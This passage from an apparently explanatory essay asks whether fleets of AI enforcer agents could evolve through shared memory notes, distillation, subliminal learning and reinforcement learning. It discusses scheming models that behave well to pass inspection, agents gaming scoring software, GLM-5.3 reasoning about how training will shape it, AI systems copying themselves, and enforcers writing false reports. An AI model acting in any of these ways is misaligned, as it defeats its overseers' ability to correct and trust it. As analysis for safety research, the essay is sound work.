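Mao and colleagues tested an audit of this kind, called SafeEvolve. When an agent writes a skill, one program rates its risk and marks the unsafe passages, and a second program can delete or narrow those passages but not add text. The system also counts the harmful results from each skill and retires skills whose count passes a threshold. On one of the four agents, this reduced the share of tasks in the new session that ended in harm from 21.3% to 4.0%. The repairs sometimes removed steps that later tasks needed. A gentler version, which checked each repair on harmless tasks, cut harm by 16.0 percentage points and kept the agent almost as useful as before.

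Telling agents to treat their memories as references and not as rules helped less. In Shao and colleagues' tests, this instruction lowered the average rate of harmful shortcuts from 71.8% to 51.4%, and the coding agent's refusal rate recovered only from 54.4% to 66.9%.

A developer could also test changes before any instance uses them. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes a system that keeps each proposed scaffold apart from the one in use. An evaluator accepts the new scaffold only if it improves on current tasks, still does what the old one did reliably, and is valid. For the enforcers, the old tasks would have to include legitimate jobs that the fleet must leave alone, so that a notebook full of "freeze first" entries would fail the test.

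The effects of a bad note are harder to remove once the note has been in use for some time. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed several hundred works and found plenty of research on screening what enters an agent's memory and on blocking harm as it occurs. They found little on repairing the descendants of a bad entry, or on what happens when the agent starts learning again. They note that one successful attempt is enough to show that an attack works, whereas a claim of recovery has to cover every place where the influence could come back. If the developer deletes the original freeze-first note, the instances that followed it may already have written the rule into other notes in different words, or an agent may have built it into a tool. If the developer has used the records for retraining, wiping the notebook won't undo what the new weights have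 learned from them.

Drexler argues on AI Prospects that in fleet learning, knowledge and patterns of behaviour continue but no individual does, so nothing has a survival drive. His definition of fleet learning refers to weight updates, but the point applies equally well to notes. It is a good answer to the worry that an enforcer will scheme to stay switched on. The instance that wrote the first freeze-first note stopped running that evening and gained nothing from the note's success.

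But selection doesn't require a lasting individual. When a pattern of behaviour continues from one set of instances to the next, that is heredity, and if some patterns continue more often than others, selection is acting on them. It could even favour a trait that is selfish in Hendrycks's sense, which doesn't require any intention. If the instances themselves scored the notes, a note ending with "rate this note highly" could spread like a chain letter without making any instance better off. The Pokémon agent's instruction to trust its own tool slightly resembles such a note.

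Rana and Singh propose that regulators assessing whether a system could evolve look for five properties: autonomous copying, traits that persist, ways of producing variation, selection pressures, and access to the outside world. The fleet with a notebook has all of them except autonomous copying, since the developer starts every instance. As long as that is true, a rule in the notebook can spread only among the instances the developer chooses to run.

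### Motives that spread through shared context

The experiments so far concern rules and habits. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that motives could spread in the same way. The essay is from Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they have harmful aims. It discusses models whose main motive is to do well in training and evaluation, which it calls fitness-seeking. Such a model is less dangerous than one with a long-term plan, because each instance cares mostly about its own current task and is easy to satisfy. However, the essay warns that this motive may not be stable once the model is in use.

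The argument is that one instance starts to pursue an ambitious goal and then passes it to other instances through memory files, shared messages or a common codebase. The first step might happen by chance, because somebody gives the instance a very ambitious task, or because a model that learned to seek rewards finds none outside training and has to work out what else to aim for. It may need to happen only once. In the second step, long-term goals have an advantage over short-term ones because almost any long-term goal gives an instance a reason to recruit others, which it would lack if it cared only about its current task. Ambitious goals would therefore tend to replace modest ones, even if they were rare at the start.

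This is an argument from selection, although the essay doesn't use Lewontin's terms. The goals vary, they pass from instance to instance through text, and some lead to more copying than others. The freeze-first notes had an advantage because the software scored them highly. An ambitious goal would have an advantage because instances holding it would work to spread it, so it is a much clearer example of a self-serving trait.

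The author calls the analysis speculative, and the evidence is thin. The essay's practical example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X. This odd persona spread through public posts, but it was not a plan. Shao et al. and Mao et al. showed that stored text can pass on a harmful procedure, which is easier than passing on a goal. Zhao et al.'s result is perhaps the most relevant, because notes about particular harmless tasks increased a general readiness to act, though that readiness is still not an aim that an agent pursues from one task to the next.

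The fleet's design affects how plausible the argument is. A motive has more ways to spread among enforcers that exchange long messages and share plans than among enforcers that read only short factual notes, such as the file names a rogue model has used. Redwood Research recommends limiting how much instances communicate in ways people cannot read, using monitors that carry no memory from one check to the next, and auditing the models' behaviour both before release and throughout their use.

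Safety tests often let a red team, people who play the attacker, control everything a model does. The essay also suggests an experiment in which the red team controls only a small and perhaps random share of the model's actions and tries to cause a failure somewhere else. A developer could run a version of this on the enforcers by planting one note that contains a goal, letting the notebook run for 20 nights, and counting the instances that act on that goal.

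## Inheritance from one trained version to the next

The developer will eventually replace the enforcer's weights. Rogue models change their disguises, better general-purpose models come out, and an enforcer that did well in spring may do badly by autumn. Suppose the developer retires version 2 and releases version 3. All 10,000 instances now start from different weights, and what happened to version 2 affects them only if some of it influenced version 3.

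Resemblance alone doesn't show whether version 3 inherited anything from version 2. The two will be alike in many ways because the same company built both for the same job, just as two cars from one factory are alike although neither is the other's parent. A better test is to ask whether version 3 would have been different if version 2 had been different, for example if version 2 had closed cases after a single scan.

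### What the developer reuses

Weights pass this test most clearly. If version 3 begins as a copy of version 2 and the developer trains it further, it starts with all of version 2's habits and keeps those that the new training doesn't change. Developers commonly build on existing weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traced downloads from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, and found that 21% went to models made by fine-tuning an earlier one, 16% to models with continued pretraining (more training on general text), and 4% to quantized copies.

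A developer can also distil version 2, which means training version 3 to imitate its outputs. Companies often do this to get a smaller, cheaper model from a large one. Here too, a different version 2 would have produced a different version 3.

A new version can also inherit traits, less obviously, from records of past enforcement. Suppose the developer trains version 3 on the case reports that version 2's instances wrote. Those instances wrote no reports on rogue models they never noticed, so version 3 gets no examples of them and may have the same blind spot. If version 2 regularly mistook one kind of legitimate job for a rogue model and nobody complained, those mistakes appear in the reports as successes.

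Other things that developers reuse, such as reward models and training recipes, fail the test. A reward model scores another model's answers during training. If it gives high scores to confident reports, versions 2 and 3 will both write confident reports, but changing version 2 would not have changed version 3. Both got the trait from the reward model, as two plants may be tall because they grow in the same soil. Correcting version 2 therefore would not fix a fault that comes from the reward model. As an example of a reused recipe, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by scaling up the fine-tuning recipe of GLM-5.2 and applying it to a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces.

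### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Version 3 might inherit a bad habit from version 2 even if the developer deletes every report that shows the habit and trains version 3 on the rest. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect, known as subliminal learning, in which a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs have nothing to do with the trait.

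Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals, including wolves. They instructed a "teacher" model to love wolves and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model that never saw the instruction about wolves, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. Then they asked the student about its preferences in 50 wordings, 100 times each. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Students that had the model's default standing instructions in both training and testing mentioned them in up to 50.4%. When the standing instructions in both stages called the model ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%.

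Cloud and colleagues explain this by the starting point that teacher and student share. In simplified form, let the student have the original weights, and let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. For a given input, let J be the table of numbers that describes how much each output shifts when each weight shifts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One small step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by

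ηJᵀJd

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether this step points the same way as d, multiply the two together. The result is η|Jd|², which cannot be negative because it is a square. On any input, therefore, the student moves partly towards the teacher's trait or not at all, but never away from it. The input can be a list of numbers, because J and d don't depend on whether a person would see a connection.

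The argument covers one small step and doesn't show how strongly the trait will appear. It also requires both models to start from the same weights. If the student starts from different weights, the gap between the models includes all their other differences, and there is no longer any guarantee about the trait.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of their starting point a teacher and student must share for the teacher's bias to pass to the student. They worked mainly with Pythia-160M, a small language model with 160 million weights, and with versions that differ in their initial random weights or the order of their training data. For each student trained on a biased teacher's numbers, they trained a control on numbers from an unbiased model. They counted how often, across many training settings, a student preferred the teacher's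 favored animal more strongly than every control did.

| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

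Every row is well above chance, so a shared starting point is not strictly necessary, though it makes a very large difference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between larger models of two families, OLMo and Qwen. When an OLMo teacher favoured cats, for example, 1.2% of the Qwen student's answers named cats, compared with 2.0% before training. The two results are compatible, because Tang and colleagues looked for any combination of settings that worked, and their strongest cross-model results in Pythia often came after training so long that it damaged the student's language.

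Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. It disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights rather than just an adapter. It also depended on context. A student that had learned to favour wolves under one set of standing instructions mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers without those instructions. Tang and colleagues dispute the claim about adapters because they found transfer in Pythia-160M when they trained all the weights. But the dependence on context matters for enforcers, because a developer who gives version 3 a new scaffold may also switch off some of what it inherited.

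On-policy distillation, which developers increasingly use, seems to pass on traits more reliably than lists of numbers do. The student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. In Tang and colleagues' tests of this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. A few hundred distinct samples, each used several times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 samples did. The training text mentioned no bears, but part of the signal came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names. In a version of the test that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing those names sharply reduced transfer but did not eliminate it.

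All this is good evidence for heredity, because the controls show what would have happened with a different teacher. The implications for a habit such as closing cases early are less clear, because most of the traits in these experiments are preferences for animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies with teachers that love owls cannot distinguish a student that has acquired the preference from one that has only become more inclined to mention owls. Inheritance is also inexact. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a trait similar but not identical to the teacher's, which in evolutionary terms is a mutation.

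One successful transfer also does not show that a trait can last. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that research on subliminal learning concerns a single round of distillation. If each round passed on a third of a trait's strength, less than half a percent of the original strength would be left after five rounds, unless something in the process kept strengthening it.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

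Evidence over several generations comes from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which used the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to build family trees. One tree begins with a language model from IBM and has 147 members over five generations. The IBM model had 18 "children", five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantized. Only two, both fine-tuned, had descendants. Trees like this have the branches that selection among versions requires.

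Laufer and colleagues measured family resemblance by comparing the models' metadata, which are short records of details such as licence, language and task. Models in the same tree were much more alike than models picked at random, and the further apart two models were in the tree, the less alike they tended to be.

Sibling models, those trained from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If each child copied its parent with a few random changes, it would resemble the parent more, because it would be one step from the parent and two steps from each sibling. The siblings must therefore have changed in the same direction. Licences differed between parent and child in about 15% of 320,065 cases, and most of the changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms. Models that supported many languages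 had children that listed only English. Documentation shrank to about half its length from parent to child.

Changes like these belong to the second term of the Price equation, not the covariance term. Suppose five security firms each adapt the same enforcer for hospitals, where a wrongful shutdown can be deadly. Each firm makes its copy more cautious, so it acts on about 20% of doubtful cases instead of the original's 30%. The average falls although no version has displaced another. Laufer and colleagues suggest market pressure as one cause of the changes they found, and it could be a cause here too. If so, people's needs can shape a population of enforcers during copying, before any selection between the copies.

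The study's weakness here is that it did not measure behaviour. Fine-tuning software may fill in some of the metadata automatically, which could make related models look more alike than they are. The finding on documentation is still worrying. A firm that adapts an enforcer four or five steps down such a family tree may receive the rule "phone the hospital first" without an explanation, and delete it to save time.

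### Is training itself a kind of selection?

Critics of the evolutionary analogy doubt that the training between one version and the next has much in common with natural selection. Drexler writes on AI Prospects that a failed organism contributes nothing further to the future of its species, whereas in gradient descent even a useless intermediate state provides information about which way to go next.

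The contrast is right about individuals but less so about populations. *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2026) treats selection as a learning process. As poorly adapted types become rarer, the make-up of the population comes to carry information about its environment. In its analysis, selection acquires this information more efficiently than comparable processes do when environments vary. A species therefore gains information from failed organisms, but only about which of the existing types did better, whereas a gradient also indicates how to adjust each weight.

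Reinforcement learning resembles selection among variants much more closely than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program can correct the weights directly because the text contains the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, the program scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

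The Price equation applies to individual attempts. Suppose version 3 practises on test servers and skips the second scan in 10% of attempts. The scoring software rewards speed, so each round of training makes these attempts 1.2 times as likely relative to the others. The variable z is 1 for an attempt that skips the scan and 0 for any other. Average fitness is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.02. The covariance of fitness and z is 0.12 − 1.02 × 0.1 = 0.018. Dividing it by 1.02 gives a rise of about 1.8 percentage points in one round, from 10% to 11.8%. If no attempt skipped the scan, the covariance would be zero and rewarding speed could not produce the habit, however large the reward.

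*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this use of the equation. The researchers first trained a very simple policy, a list of possible actions and their probabilities, with a standard reinforcement learning method that compares attempts with one another. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the researchers gave the actions a trait correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the Price equation tracked the changes very closely. They then applied the same procedure to small language models. Biologists say that blue leaves "hitchhike" when they spread because tall plants happen to have them. An enforcer could acquire an unrewarded habit in the same way.

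In December 2026, researchers at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for scheming, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces a related framework, "Trait Selection Decomposition", which measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The measurements are meant to give researchers a common way to compare and test the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject.

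Reinforcement learning does involve cumulative selection among behaviours, by the broad definition. It is less clear what carries these behaviours from one round to the next. One candidate is the circuit, a group of connected parts of the network that together perform some computation. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) began with the idea that circuits compete under training as units of selection, and came to think that the hard problem is defining a circuit. Different definitions lead to very different predictions. Biologists had a similar problem defining genes for decades and still made progress, but they could count offspring.

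### The behavioural selection model

People worry more about an enforcer's motives than its habits, because motives determine what it will do in situations that training didn't cover. The behavioural selection model is an attempt to connect the two. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, meaning any computation inside the AI that affects its actions. For example, one pattern might make an enforcer run a second scan whenever a suspicious program stops. A motive is a pattern that favours whatever actions the AI predicts will lead to a particular result. Calling it a motive is a way of predicting behaviour and doesn't imply that the AI has feelings.

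The central claim is that training and release tend to leave an AI with patterns whose behaviour causes those same patterns to be kept. To apply it, one draws a causal graph, a diagram of what leads to what. For an enforcer it could run like this:

1. In a training exercise, the enforcer searches a test server, shuts some programs down and writes a report.
2. These actions affect whether the scoring software finds a rogue model still running, and how a reward model rates the report.
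3. Those two results determine the reward.
4. The reward strengthens the patterns that produced the actions.
5. The developer inspects the trained version and decides whether to release it.
6. After release, the patterns affect what thousands of instances do, and therefore what happens on clients' networks and beyond.

An enforcer's motive can be aimed at almost any point along the chain and still do well in this process. High reward leads to being kept, so an enforcer that aims for it gets kept. So does one that aims at something after step 6, because it has to get through the earlier steps first.

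The motive that the developer intends, leaving the server free of rogue models, is at a slight disadvantage because the scoring software will sometimes be wrong. For example, it may flag a legitimate program and deduct points if the enforcer leaves that program running. An enforcer with the intended motive would leave it running and lose the points, while one that aims at the score would shut it down.

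Developers can try to tell motives apart with what researchers call an honest test, in which they credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. The model makes different predictions for different motives:

| What the enforcer aims at | In training exercises | In an honest test | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers free of rogue models | Does the job, and loses points where the scoring is wrong | Declines | Goes on doing the job |
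| A high reward | Does whatever scores well | Accepts | Probably acts as if somebody were still scoring it |
| A long-term goal that requires being in service | Does whatever scores well | Declines, to avoid rejection | Does the job until it can pursue the goal |
| Many small things, each useful in some exercises | Does whatever scores well in familiar cases | Depends on the mixture | Depends on which habits a new case triggers |

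The third row, which describes what researchers call a scheming model, bears most directly on the sceptic's argument that an enforcer has no stake in being copied because it has no offspring. A pattern that leads the enforcer to protect its place in service can spread through training even if no instance has offspring or benefits from being copied, simply because enforcers with that pattern score well and pass inspection. Inspection can even make the problem worse, because it removes enforcers that openly aim at reward but passes schemers if the developer can't detect them.

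The model only ranks motives by how well they survive, though, and does little to predict which ones will arise. Its proponents compare it to updating a prior belief on new evidence. Selection supplies the evidence, and the prior includes everything else that influences an AI's motives, such as the human writing it learned from in pretraining. Many current AIs probably finish training without having tried some of the shortcuts that would have earned more reward, so training never reinforced those shortcuts. The order of attempts also matters, because an enforcer that loses points for a shortcut early in training may never try a subtler version that would have worked.

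Researchers also disagree about how common schemers are to start with. Some expect schemers to be more likely than models that aim at reward, because almost any long-term goal would give an AI a reason to behave well until release, and there are far more such goals than ways to aim at reward. Critics reply that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn. Another argument against schemers being common is that a schemer has to work out what situation it is in, and a mistake can expose it, while a model that just aims at reward needs less reasoning to get the same score.

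In a later clarification, the model's proponents conceded that it also leaves out something larger. An AI that reflects on its own aims may change them, and this reflection might be the main source of its motives. They point out that ancestral selection explains only part of human motivation and that culture explains much of the rest. They expect something similar in AI once instances have better memory and communicate more, so an enforcer's motives could keep changing after release, and the shared notebook would then matter as much as the training exercises.

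### Models that reason about their own training

A schemer has to connect its current actions with how later training will change it. Some models show signs of being able to do this. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that, in transcripts from standard tests at Apollo Research, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. In some transcripts it reasoned that a misaligned action might be reinforced and so become more likely later. In others it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the tests did not mention training.

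They call this update-aware reasoning. The danger is that a model with bad goals could behave well throughout training to keep those goals from being changed. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it apparently believed its developers shared. Højmark and Newman think the habit probably grew out of elaborate reasoning about how to score well during reinforcement learning. That fits OpenAI's finding that, by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, one of its models reasoned so elaborately that researchers had trouble telling whether it thought it was in training.

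This evidence shows that at least one widely available model produces the reasoning a schemer would need. The transcripts came from tests, which don't change a model's weights, so they don't show that the reasoning ever changed what a later version learned. To show an effect on heredity, somebody would have to train two successors, one on episodes that included such reasoning and one on similar episodes without it, and find a difference in the goals they kept.

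The LessWrong post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports that models sometimes describe their successors as future versions of themselves. If an enforcer did so, its records might not show only how it judged each case. Version 3, knowing that its case reports will help to train version 4, might handle a doubtful case in a certain way partly because of the example it will set. Crop breeding has no equivalent, since maize doesn't adjust its growth according to which seed the farmer will save.

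### Redesign, borrowing and removal

The simplest objection to heredity between versions is that the developer can start afresh. It might build version 4 on another company's general-purpose model, with a different architecture. Version 4 would then lose much of what passes through weights and outputs. Transfer between Pythia and OLMo was rare and mostly small, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports substantially weaker transfer across models than within one. A developer who suspects that hidden faults have been building up over successive versions therefore has a fairly strong remedy, if it can afford it.

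Redesign does much less to stop inheritance through the developer's own archive. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behavioural standards companies set for current models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. The companies don't intend this. OpenAI describes its specification as applying zero to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its constitution for Claude to change in important ways. If a specification for enforcers puts too much weight on closing cases quickly, and the company reuses it for version 4, the new architecture won't correct that.

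Borrowing between companies makes lineages harder to separate. Drexler observes that birds evolved wings that bats will never share, whereas any team that publishes a useful idea gives it to every other team. Constant exchange of methods between companies' enforcers wouldn't by itself rule out evolution. Bacteria evolve even though they pass genes to unrelated bacteria, which is often how antibiotic resistance spreads. But one has to follow the method or trait from one lineage to another, as well as the version. Borrowing can also carry unwanted traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes recent work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects. A collection of case reports from many clients would be broad, so a company that bought a rival's reports might also get some of the rival's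 habits.

Finally, developers remove traits they dislike, and their tools for doing so are improving. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* describes a training method that suppresses a hidden trait while preserving the student's performance on its task. The tests in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identified traits from the change in a student's weights, without access to the training data. A developer using both methods could check version 3 for unwanted traits and train some of them out.

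Removal is a form of selection, usually for the better, but it works only on traits that somebody has thought to look for. A test for premature closing will probably catch an enforcer that closes cases after one scan. An enforcer that runs both scans but chooses a second one that rarely finds anything would pass that test, and its reports would go into the training data for version 4.

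## Human deployment choices: breeding or natural selection

Officials choose among enforcers even when they have no part in building them. A city may buy one product instead of another, extend a contract for two years, or switch off a version that embarrassed it. These decisions are selection in Price's broad sense whenever an enforcer's traits influence how many servers it runs on. But the officials are only trying to get a good enforcer for next year, not to change what enforcers are like.

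Charles Darwin thought that choices of this kind had transformed domestic animals. In the first chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (1859, online at Project Gutenberg), he distinguished two ways in which people select the animals they breed. In methodical selection, the breeder has a goal. Sir John Sebright, for example, said he could produce any given feather in a pigeon in three years but needed six for the head and beak. In Saxony, people who selected merino sheep for a living put each sheep on a table and studied it like a picture, three times, months apart, before choosing which to breed from.

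In unconscious selection, people want only to own good animals, not to alter the breed. A man who keeps pointers, for example, gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those. Darwin believed that this would change any breed if it went on for centuries. He described two flocks of Leicester sheep whose owners, Buckley and Burgess, had each bred purely from the same original stock for more than fifty years. Neither wanted to create a new strain, yet the two flocks came to look like different varieties. Similarly, the parent of all fantail pigeons may have had just fourteen slightly spread tail feathers, and whoever first chose it "never dreamed what the descendants of that pigeon would become".

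*The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection" and their significance* (Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández, 2026) traces how Darwin developed the idea of unconscious selection in a later book. People who keep an animal for one trait also preserve its other traits, including some nobody sought, and over generations these can make breeds diverge. Darwin came to see unconscious selection as a bridge between deliberate breeding and natural selection.

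He also noted that breeders of both kinds can hardly select anything that is not visible from the outside, and that they seldom care about the rest. An official renewing an enforcer's contract sees the price, the monthly report and the complaints, but not the programs the enforcer failed to examine.

### Darwinian spaces

Godfrey-Smith uses a framework of Darwinian spaces to judge how closely something resembles the clearest cases of evolution by natural selection, instead of classifying it as evolving that way or not. Each dimension of the space is one way populations can differ. Four of the dimensions in the table below are Godfrey-Smith's. Boudry and Friederich add the last three when they apply the framework to AI.

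| Dimension | Clearest cases of natural selection | AI enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with some mutations | Almost perfect for weights, lower for notes that instances rewrite |
| Reproductive specialisation | A separate germ line | A master copy, though notes and records can feed into successors |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | Small changes mostly have small effects | Uneven, since deleting one rule can change everything an enforcer does |
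| Dependence of success on a variant's own traits | Strong | Mixed, since location and sales contacts also matter |
| Route of inheritance | From a few parents | Also from rival companies and much older versions |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often a whole new model |
| Direction by intelligent agents | None | Engineers design variants and people choose among them |

A fitness landscape is a map on which height represents fitness. A population can climb a smooth landscape by small steps, but on a rugged one a small step may sharply reduce its fitness.

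By these measures, enforcers are a marginal case, but their evolution need not be slow or weak. Selective breeding is also far from the clearest cases, yet Darwin reported that eminent breeders had greatly modified some breeds of cattle and sheep within a single lifetime. The framework does affect which predictions about wild animals can be applied to enforcers.

Boudry and Friederich consider the last dimension the most important. People can use foresight both when they design variants and when they choose among them, and the choosing matters more. Natural selection usually favours animals that preserve themselves and compete for resources, but dog breeders often favoured the opposite. They killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, which made dogs meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich expect the same of AI as long as companies and customers reject systems that seem selfish.

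Domestication depends only on who controls reproduction, so even the house cat is incompletely domesticated, since most cats choose their own mates. Domestication also doesn't guarantee safety. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Safety depends on what the breeders want, and probably also on which traits they can observe.

Their argument about markets best shows why it matters what buyers can see. Hendrycks expects competition to produce selfish AI, and they answer that competition has made flying safer. Passengers want safe flights, investigators examine every accident, and airlines that neglect safety can lose their reputation or their business. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. But everybody hears about a plane crash, whereas a client may never find out that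 its enforcer missed a rogue model, and then the failure can't affect the client's next purchase.

They also discuss an AI that understands how people are choosing and hides its selfish aims. They agree that such an AI could subvert its own domestication, but it would already have to be selfish, so selection would not explain where the selfishness came from. For the process to be Darwinian, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers ever noticing and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that. Their doubt seems reasonable for dominance-seeking, but enforcers could acquire a milder fault this way, such as a tendency to write up uncertain cases as solved, because it needs no initial selfish aim and is hard to notice.

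### The exchange in PNAS

The 2026 dispute began with *Evolvable AI*, a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that separates two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without human control. An ecosystem example is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved in it, and then parasites of the parasites. Tierra ran in isolation, so its programs could not spread to other computers.

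Boudry accepts the division, which closely matches his own between domesticated and feral AI. He replied in a letter to the journal, a shortened version of his essay about the brooms. Müller and his co-authors answered in July, and Boudry responded again on his website. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how reassuring human control is in the meantime.

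**Intelligence and control.** Müller and his co-authors doubt that animal breeding is a good guide to the breeder scenario. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, breeders of animals and plants selected for traits that did not affect people's ability to control reproduction. For example, a cow that gives more milk is no better at opening gates. AI developers, by contrast, select for intelligence, and people stay in control in large part because of their advantage in intelligence.

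Boudry responds with the example of chess computers, which developers have selected for playing strength for decades. They now far outplay every human but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for self-preservation doesn't arise from intelligence alone, so somebody has to program it or blind selection has to produce it over thousands of generations.

The chess example is good evidence that skill at a task need not bring a wish to dominate. It is weaker evidence that people can check an AI's work, because a chess program can act only within the game and anyone can see who won. An enforcer acts on other people's servers, and its client relies on its account of what it did there. A version that is better at finding rogue models will probably also be better at writing reports that officials cannot fault, whether or not they are true. This objection therefore applies even if the developer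 makes every copy.

Müller and his co-authors also say that Boudry and Friederich largely assume central control. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify it, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which variants spread. Müller and his co-authors think this looks more like ecology than animal breeding.

Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people, often without any plan, produced the crop varieties and dog breeds of the Middle Ages. He adds that varied tastes make it less likely that all AI will converge on one type, such as a selfish one, just as dogs have diverged in many directions.

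If one developer makes every copy of an enforcer, the objection mostly fails for copying. But many clients may still choose among the developer's products, and Boudry's answer then depends on those clients wanting different things, as dog owners did when they wanted herders, hunters and companions. City governments buying enforcers probably all want a low price, few complaints and many closed cases, so their separate decisions could favor the same traits.

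Müller and his co-authors say that even if a company selects for docility, a platform that later uses its model may select for engagement, and markets may reward an early release over a safe one. They suggest that selfish traits can return in this way. They also ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating ingredient.

Boudry thinks this use of "selfish" explains nothing. One could equally say that poodle genes manipulate people's fondness for fluffy dogs. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and the harm came from the companies' pursuit of profit, not from any purpose in the cigarettes. He is right that the word adds little, but cigarettes harm smokers whether or not we call them selfish, and a bad enforcer likewise harms its client. The objection does apply to centrally copied enforcers, because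 the developer may select for accuracy while the client's purchasing department selects for low cost, and both choices affect which version runs.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) mainly argues that people can evaluate complex AI only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. A trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this worse.

Boudry concedes that this is probably true and involves some risk, but says the same was true of all breeding until recently. Breeders chose dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. *The Selfish Machine?* acknowledges that such breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again.

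Breeding has an advantage over releasing a new enforcer, because a bad result usually starts small. If a new variety of potato poisons the people who eat the first harvest, the growers can stop growing it. Suppose instead that a new version of an enforcer makes a disastrous mistake in one doubtful case out of 100,000. A client who tests it on 10,000 such cases has about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster. If the client then starts 10,000 instances, and each handles ten doubtful cases a week, it should expect about one disaster a week. Central control of copying doesn't help with this problem and may increase the harm, because the developer can put the same fault on every server in one evening, but it also makes the fault easier to withdraw once somebody has recognised it.

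Müller and his co-authors argue that deception gives an AI leverage over people, whether it evolved or emerged from training. The AI might use that leverage to gain further abilities, including reproduction with heritable variation, and the ecosystem scenario could follow. Boudry thinks that training produces only the appearance of deception. In his view, a model that lies in a story about a rogue AI has no interest in lying, just as a model that declares its love in a romance novel isn't in love.

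He may be right about motives, but an official who believes a false report makes the same decision whatever the motive behind it. The argument from leverage is more speculative for enforcers, because it only works if the false reports lead people to give up control over copying. That is possible, since enforcers will ask for access to servers as part of their job and clients will often have good reasons to grant it.

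**Urgency and precaution.** The reply cites tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or by breaking into other computers. Müller and his co-authors don't think evolution caused this copying, but they think the copying allows the ecosystem scenario to begin. They want regulation immediately, citing the precautionary principle that a lack of full certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage.

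Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents, but he distrusts the precautionary principle because it covers the risks of a new technology and leaves out the harm of doing without it. His example is the opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of fossil fuels and so caused tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution.

These arguments apply mainly to the AIs that enforcers would hunt. Müller and his co-authors chiefly recommend that people keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. An enforcer whose developer makes every copy already meets this condition. Precaution doesn't settle whether to deploy enforcers, because leaving self-copying AI unpoliced could also cause irreversible damage.

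### The flattering update of April 2025

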